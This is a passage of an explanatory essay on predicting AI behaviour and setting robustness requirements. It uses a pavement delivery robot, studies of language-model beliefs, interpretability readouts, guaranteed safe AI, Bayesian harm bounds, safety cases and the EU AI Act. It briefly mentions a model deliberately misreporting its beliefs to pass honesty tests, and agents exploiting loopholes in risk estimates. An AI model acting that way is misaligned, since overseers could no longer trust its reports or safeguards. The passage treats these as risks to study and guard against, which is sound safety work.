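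In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the model's diagnosis gave information about the true condition beyond its stated probability, so the models were using something they had not reported. The stronger models' diagnoses usually added little. Taking the diagnosis into account reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether diagnoses shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one. Passing both tests would not prove that a model was honest, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

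Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, got more encouraging results by inferring a model's beliefs from many answers. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test a patient. The decision questions described the stakes as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, or as a bet. Smolin and Wilder then used a statistical model to summarise the language model's belief about each case as a single number, and predicted held-out answers from that number.

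For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate even when the subject area or the way of describing the stakes was new to the statistical model. Using a single stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models were much less consistent and often became more reluctant to act when the same decision was described as a bet.

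This is good evidence that treating a capable language model as a maximiser of expected utility is a reasonable approximation, at least for single decisions with two options. The limit that Bellot and colleagues found still applies, because Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from the model's other answers about the same case. Their observer had therefore already questioned the model about the situation in which it would act. An observer of the medical agent could similarly ask it how well each treatment would work in patients who take the second drug. If the agent can answer and does so honestly, the observer can distinguish model 1 from model 2.

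Even if a model reports its belief honestly in one run, it may act on a different belief in another. Smolin and Wilder examined two models more closely, sampling several passages of reasoning about the same case and then asking for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written. Smolin and Wilder did not test agents that work over many steps, which write far more reasoning before they act.

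### Looking inside the system

These limits apply to people who can observe the system but not run it. Anyone with a copy can run it on a new input and see what it does. For example, LeWM's developers could give its planner an image of an L-shaped block and read the plan it produces. This is the most reliable way to predict a decision, but it requires the right input. Predicting a long sequence of decisions also requires knowing how the world will respond to each one, because the response determines the next input.

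Inspectors could predict more by reading the agent's internal model itself. If they could tell whether a medical agent had something like model 1 or model 2, they could predict its choices in situations for which they had no inputs. Some evidence suggests that internal information can improve forecasts. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether the language model Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after its prompts changed.

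One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found where the model represents intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. For each new prompt, the team copied the activity that encodes such a result into the model's runs on other prompts it had answered correctly. They then checked whether the output changed as it should. If it did, the model was probably using its normal method on the new prompt and had probably answered it correctly.

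After a change in currency format, this check separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence. An ordinary probe of the model's activity at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar prompts but only 0.627 after the change. The check was the best method for eight of the ten kinds of change tested. So a signal that helps cause the answer seems to remain more reliable after a shift than one that merely accompanied correct answers in the past.

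These were mild shifts, such as typing errors, rephrased questions or another language, and the correct way to solve each task stayed the same. The method also predicts only whether an answer will be right, not which wrong answer the model will give. Most importantly, someone has to discover the mechanism before the method can be used. The method had little advantage on MMLU, a broad exam whose questions share little structure beyond the multiple-choice format.

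Arghal and colleagues came closer to reading a world model. They trained a small network to reconstruct each maze from the internal activity of the agent, GPT-OSS-20B, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The reconstructed maps were blurred, but they usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were the best ones on the reconstructed map. Of its mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been correct moves on that map, which suggests that many of the agent's errors came from a wrong picture of the maze rather than from a lack of purpose.

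The reconstructed map was less useful than the real one for predicting the agent's moves. An observer who ignored the agent's internal activity and assumed it would make the best move in the real maze would have been right about 87% of the time. The reconstructed map is better at explaining the agent's mistakes, but some of its matches with them must be coincidences, since the agent has only four directions to choose from.

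It is also uncertain whether the agent uses the information that the small network found. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the positions they had been reading, the agent's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the team altered all the layers at once at certain other positions in the text. Vafa and colleagues, in their work on orbits, tried to avoid this weakness of readouts, which can find information that a model doesn't use.

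Another risk is that a powerful readout may itself compute some of the information that inspectors attribute to the system. A simple linear readout identified only 39% of squares in mazes where the more flexible readout identified 76%. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves an extreme version of this problem for methods that match a network's internal activity to a proposed algorithm. If the matching can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm fits any network perfectly. In the paper's experiments, even networks with random weights matched the proposed algorithms almost perfectly. Using only simple readouts avoids this problem, but may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

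A successful match may also not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small trained networks and found many different circuits that each accounted perfectly for the same behaviour. A single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and some of the explanations were incompatible even though they passed strict causal tests. Inspectors who find one explanation that fits are therefore much like the observer who cannot choose between model 1 and model 2. Unlike that observer, though, they can look for an input on which two explanations predict different outputs and run the network on it.

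## What would a robustness requirement have to say, and what evidence could meet it?

A regulator who cannot predict everything a machine will do can still demand evidence about the conditions that matter most. Requiring a robot to "be robust" is too vague, because no test result could show that the robot had failed to meet the requirement. A usable requirement must name the changes it covers, set a measure and a threshold, state what the machine must do in all other conditions, and specify which evidence counts.

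### A requirement for one delivery robot

Suppose a city is considering a robot that carries parcels along its pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. The robot plans with a learned world model. The city might require the following.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | Any pavement in the city where the robot can brake at 1.5 m/s² or more; daylight or working street lamps; loads up to 10 kg; people walking, running or in wheelchairs; temporary barriers; one dirty camera; any two of these changes together |
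| Measure and threshold | The robot hits a person while moving in fewer than one trip in 10,000, with 95% confidence, under each listed condition. It completes at least 95% of trips |
| Behaviour in all other conditions | Finish any road crossing already under way, stop at the edge of the pavement, turn on the lights and call an operator |
| Evidence accepted | Real trips on randomly chosen routes at randomly chosen times, with one fixed version of the software, run by an independent tester |

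The requirement describes slippery pavements by braking force because a robot can change its behaviour at a limit only if it can detect that limit. Ice and rain may look alike to a camera, but the robot can measure its grip by braking briefly at the start of each street.

The threshold is an absolute rate of harm, because a robot that hit people equally often in all weathers would score well on a ratio like the one Rabanser and colleagues use. The city also needs the completion rate, because a robot could meet the threshold by never leaving its depot.

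### How many trips without a collision?

Let $p$ be the unknown chance that the robot hits someone on a trip, and suppose that trips are independent. The chance of $n$ trips in a row without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. A tester can look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trips without a collision, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the collision rate is at most about $3/n$. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

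Meeting the city's threshold of one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 clean trips. Fifty robots that each make 20 trips a day would finish in a month. One collision would raise the number to about 47,000. A threshold of one in a million would take three million clean trips, or more than eight years with the same fleet. Strictly speaking, the count would also start again after every software update.

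The result applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. If one trip in 100 passes a temporary barrier, 30,000 clean trips include about 300 with barriers, which is only enough to put an upper bound of 1% on the collision rate near barriers. Meeting the threshold for barriers takes 30,000 clean trips past barriers. One trip can count towards several conditions, such as a heavy load on a wet night, but rare pairs will still need staged trials. A hundred trips past the same barrier on the same afternoon also provide much less evidence than 100 independent trips.

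People may change their behaviour too. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. By the formula above, "probably" means a confidence of about 63%, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. They add that this conclusion could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around driverless cars. In the city, children might learn that the robot always stops and start jumping in front of it.

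Engineers can demonstrate lower failure rates with fewer trials by combining independent parts. If a camera and a laser sensor each miss a person once in 1,000 trips, and their failures are independent, both miss on the same trip once in a million. About 3,000 trips without a miss would support each sensor's individual rate. But if fog causes 1% of each sensor's failures and always disables both together, both would fail about once in 100,000 trips, ten times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Ruling out such a shared cause by testing alone would take about three million trips without a joint failure.

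### Proving safety within a model

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check that the system meets the specification. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

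This use of "world model" covers more than learned predictors. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A learned black-box simulator is at level 1 of 5, and a predictor like LeWM's would belong there. Models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models formally checked against the laws of physics are at level 4.

A small proof for the delivery robot shows how the components fit together. The specification is that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. The world model assumes that the robot reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more. From full speed, it then stops within 1.3 seconds and 1.2 metres. The model also assumes that people can move in any direction at up to 4 metres per second, a running pace, so a person can cover at most 5.2 metres in that time. The robot therefore meets the specification if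 it starts to brake whenever anyone comes within

$$1.2 + 4 \times 1.3 = 6.4 \text{ metres}$$

and stays still until they have moved away. The proof holds whatever the learned planner proposes, as long as a simple braking controller can overrule it. On a busy pavement, though, someone is nearly always within 6.4 metres, so the robot would hardly ever move. Limiting its speed to 0.5 metres per second reduces the distance to 2.8 metres, at the price of slow deliveries.

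### Objections to formal guarantees

Critics doubt that anyone can model people well enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour perhaps can't be both accurate and easy to interpret. They reply that the model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier can check safety for every one. The robot's proof does this by letting a person run in any direction. The method works, but it makes the robot very cautious, because the robot treats every pedestrian as someone who might suddenly sprint at it.

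The specification is also hard to write. A delivery robot that never touches anyone might still block a wheelchair ramp or force a pedestrian into the road. The word "harm" covers these cases but is vague, and a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can often specify safety for a whole system even when they cannot do so for its parts. For example, nobody can formally define a correctly recognised pedestrian, but "no collisions" is easy to define. They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a specification too, and that AI systems can help to draft and criticise them. These replies are convincing for the delivery robot but weaker for a general-purpose assistant, which could cause too many kinds of harm to fit in a short list.

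The most serious objection is that the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should include its own uncertainty, and give a simple formula for doing so. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that is safe in the model will be safe in reality over $n$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 12,000 steps in a 20-minute trip. To keep the risk per trip below one in 10,000, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about one in 120 million. Confirming that by observation would take 360 million steps without an error, or 30,000 trips, as many as the direct test requires.

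A proof therefore does not reduce the testing needed if the only evidence for its model is a record of ordinary trips. A proof is useful when engineers can check the model's assumptions separately and under harsher conditions. They can measure braking on the most slippery permitted surface in an afternoon, and the result will hold on streets where the robot has never been. The assumption that the robot detects every person within 6.4 metres is much harder to check, because it depends on a learned vision system.

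Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least opens those assumptions to criticism. They are right, and this is perhaps the best reason to build one. They argue further that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world it acts in must be possible to model accurately. That may be true of deliberate plans, but a robot without an accurate model can still hurt someone by misjudging a patch of ice.

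### Bounding harm across rival theories

If several models fit the data, a cautious system can consider the predictions of each. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. The highest risk any member predicts is always a safe upper limit, but if the committee included every far-fetched theory, that limit would rule out every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep only the theories that are still plausible given the data.

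Suppose the robot is about to go down a ramp and has three theories about its surface.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Wet | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Icy | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The probability-weighted average risk is 0.0085, so the robot goes ahead if it may accept risks of up to 0.05. Under the cautious rule, a theory stays on the committee if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the icy theory drops out, the highest remaining risk is 0.02, and the robot still goes ahead. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the icy theory stays, the highest risk is 0.30, and the robot refuses.

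The theorem shows how small $\alpha$ has to be. Let $P^*$ be the probability that the system gave the true theory before it saw any data. If

$$\alpha < \delta P^*$$

then, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the committee's highest prediction is never below the true risk, at any time or for any action. The reason is that the true theory generates the data, so the data rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta P^*$ is at most $\delta$, and above that level it always keeps its place on the committee. If the true theory started at 0.25 and the designers want 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0125.

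This result is attractive because it does not require new situations to resemble old ones. The robot can move from summer to winter and the guarantee still holds, as long as one of its theories describes both seasons correctly. If none does, for example because none includes the magnet under the pavement, the guarantee no longer holds. A system with millions of theories also gives each one a tiny initial probability. $\alpha$ then has to be tiny too, which lets many strange theories that predict disaster onto the committee.

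The paper tested this caution in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and any reward above a fixed level caused an explosion that ended the game. Across 10,000 games per setting, a small $\alpha$ blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. An $\alpha$ close to 1 blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. With values in between, the method was not clearly better than averaging the theories' predictions.

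Small risks also add up. Even a safeguard given the true theory failed to prevent many explosions when it was set to allow risks of up to 10% per action. Twenty-five actions that each carried the full 10% risk would cause an explosion in 93% of games. The robot's limit of 0.05 per decision would be far too high for a machine that makes 12,000 decisions per trip.

Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles, including the amount of computation needed to calculate the probabilities and the errors of any neural network that estimates them. They ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Planners already exploit errors in their world models in a similar way.

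### Progress since 2024

A British programme to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has changed course. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, supports the programme with £59 million, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its outputs first.

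In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the machine learning part of the programme because it expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Ammann, the current director, reports in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million has moved to software tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, but the first-round projects continue.

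Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because proofs have already worked there. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take a lot of expert labour, and AI agents can now do more of it. But this does not solve the delivery robot's main problem. A proof about a processor can refer to the processor's written design, and nobody has a complete description of a pavement that could serve the same purpose.

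### Safety cases and unknown hazards

Engineers in other industries usually restrict where and how a machine operates rather than try to prove it safe everywhere. They then write a safety case, a structured argument that the machine is safe enough for that use, with evidence for each claim. For the delivery robot, they might argue that it runs only where its brakes are strong enough, that it detects people in time, and that its braking controller can always override the planner. They could support the first claim with brake measurements, the second with detection trials, and the third with a formal proof. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately.

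Theory can make such an argument much stronger than a test record can. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Learned world models fit awkwardly into this practice. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes prediction from assurance, which means justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe. Zou observes that world models usually leave out operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty, causal dependencies and acceptable behaviour, all of which a safety case must include.

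Zou also warns that the planner, the simulator, the monitor and the safety case may each contain a different version of the operating limits. If the delivery robot's simulator assumed brakes twice as strong as those in the safety case, its results would not be valid evidence for that safety case. Writing the limits down once, outside the learned model, and testing every component against them would prevent this mismatch.

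A safety case also has to deal with hazards that nobody has listed. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise without any part being broken, as when a camera works as designed but misses a person in a reflective coat. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting the vehicle's use. They look for the unknown ones through varied testing and monitoring, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The maker of a pavement robot could adopt the same method voluntarily.

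A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed can help estimate how much the search has missed. The chance that the next trip reveals a new kind of hazard is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trips. If 30,000 trips have revealed 12 kinds of hazard once each, about one trip in 2,500 will reveal a new kind. Most new kinds may not cause a collision, but the rate is four times the city's collision threshold, so the engineers would have good reason to keep searching. Like the $3/n$ rule, the estimate holds only for conditions like those already sampled.

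### Releasing the robot in stages

The city could also expand the robot's permissions gradually, based on its performance. It might start with 3,000 trips with an attendant walking alongside, continue with 30,000 trips on quiet streets, and allow it on busy streets last. Each stage produces evidence under real conditions, including some that nobody thought to test.

Each stage exposes people to risks that the previous stage could not rule out. Completing 3,000 trips without a collision is compatible with a collision rate of one in 1,000, which would mean about 30 collisions in the next 30,000 trips. Stopping the whole fleet after the first collision would greatly reduce that number, since at that rate the first collision would come after about 1,000 trips on average. This rule is acceptable only if the first collision is likely to be minor, which is why speed and weight limits matter most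 in the early stages. The rule gives less protection against a trigger that affects all the robots at once.

Monitoring can also check assumptions before anyone gets hurt. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and having a trustworthy backup controller take over if they appear. They also suggest approvals that expire, so a system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. For the delivery robot, a permit might expire each autumn and require new braking tests before the first frost. But a monitor can miss changes that leave its signals normal, so it cannot replace evidence about how the robot behaves when no alarm sounds.

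### Can simulated trips count?

Three million trips are easy to simulate, and companies now use learned world models to generate rare scenes for those trips. Waymo presented one such model in February 2026. It builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and can generate camera and laser data for events such as a tornado near the road. No fleet could collect enough real examples of such events.

How much a simulated trip is worth depends on whether the simulator reproduces the failures that would happen in reality. Suppose it reproduces a share $s$ of them. After $n$ simulated trips without a failure, the limit on the real failure rate is

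$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

If the simulator reproduces half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many trips. If the simulator never makes the robot skid, because its training data contained no ice, $s$ is zero for skids and no number of trips is enough.

Engineers can estimate $s$ by causing failures on a test track and checking whether the simulator predicts them. If it reproduces 20 out of 20, they can be 95% confident that it reproduces at least 86% of failures of that kind. But this takes real failures in the same conditions, and engineers don't have those for the scenes that a simulator has to invent. A generated tornado may look convincing, but there may be no recording of how cars move around a real one.

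Earlier generators made obvious mistakes. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues collected examples from three driving-scene generators. One placed vehicles outside the drivable area, another predicted serious violations of basic traffic rules, and in a video from the third, parked cars vanished from one frame to the next. Newer models produce much better images, so mistakes are harder to spot, but the physics can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that models trained only on safe driving are biased towards predicting safe outcomes. A bad planner would pass a test in a simulator with that bias.

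Wang and colleagues say that a model can be trusted as an evaluator only if it is independent enough of the system under test and its simulated conditions cover the real operating conditions. If the delivery robot's planner and its simulator learned from the same recordings, both may have learned that wet pavement never increases stopping distance, so a plan that brakes too late would look safe in both.

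Learned simulators are much better at finding failures than at showing that none exist. When a simulated robot hits a pedestrian beside a barrier, engineers can stage the scene with a dummy and see whether the real robot does the same. A false alarm wastes a day on the track, but a failure that the simulator cannot produce may go unnoticed until it injures someone. The city could therefore use simulated trips to choose the real tests, and count the simulated trips towards the threshold only in conditions where the tester had measured $s$.

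### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a general robustness duty that does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the text, which requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

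The article leaves most of the city's four parts for others to specify. It names no particular changes in conditions and sets no threshold. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans only as one way a provider may achieve robustness. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to do the same for robustness. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The vagueness is understandable, since a law that covers both medical devices and recruitment software could hardly set one numerical threshold, but the numbers then have to come from technical standards.

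Those standards are late, which is partly why legislators postponed the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page.

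The delivery robot probably counts as machinery, and under the amendment Article 15 will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027 (Intertek, *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*), so the robot's maker will have general safety duties before the AI-specific ones apply.

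Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee, and calls the wait a two-year limbo. Until then, a city that wanted a specific collision threshold for its pavements would have to write one into its own permit or contract, if national law allowed it.
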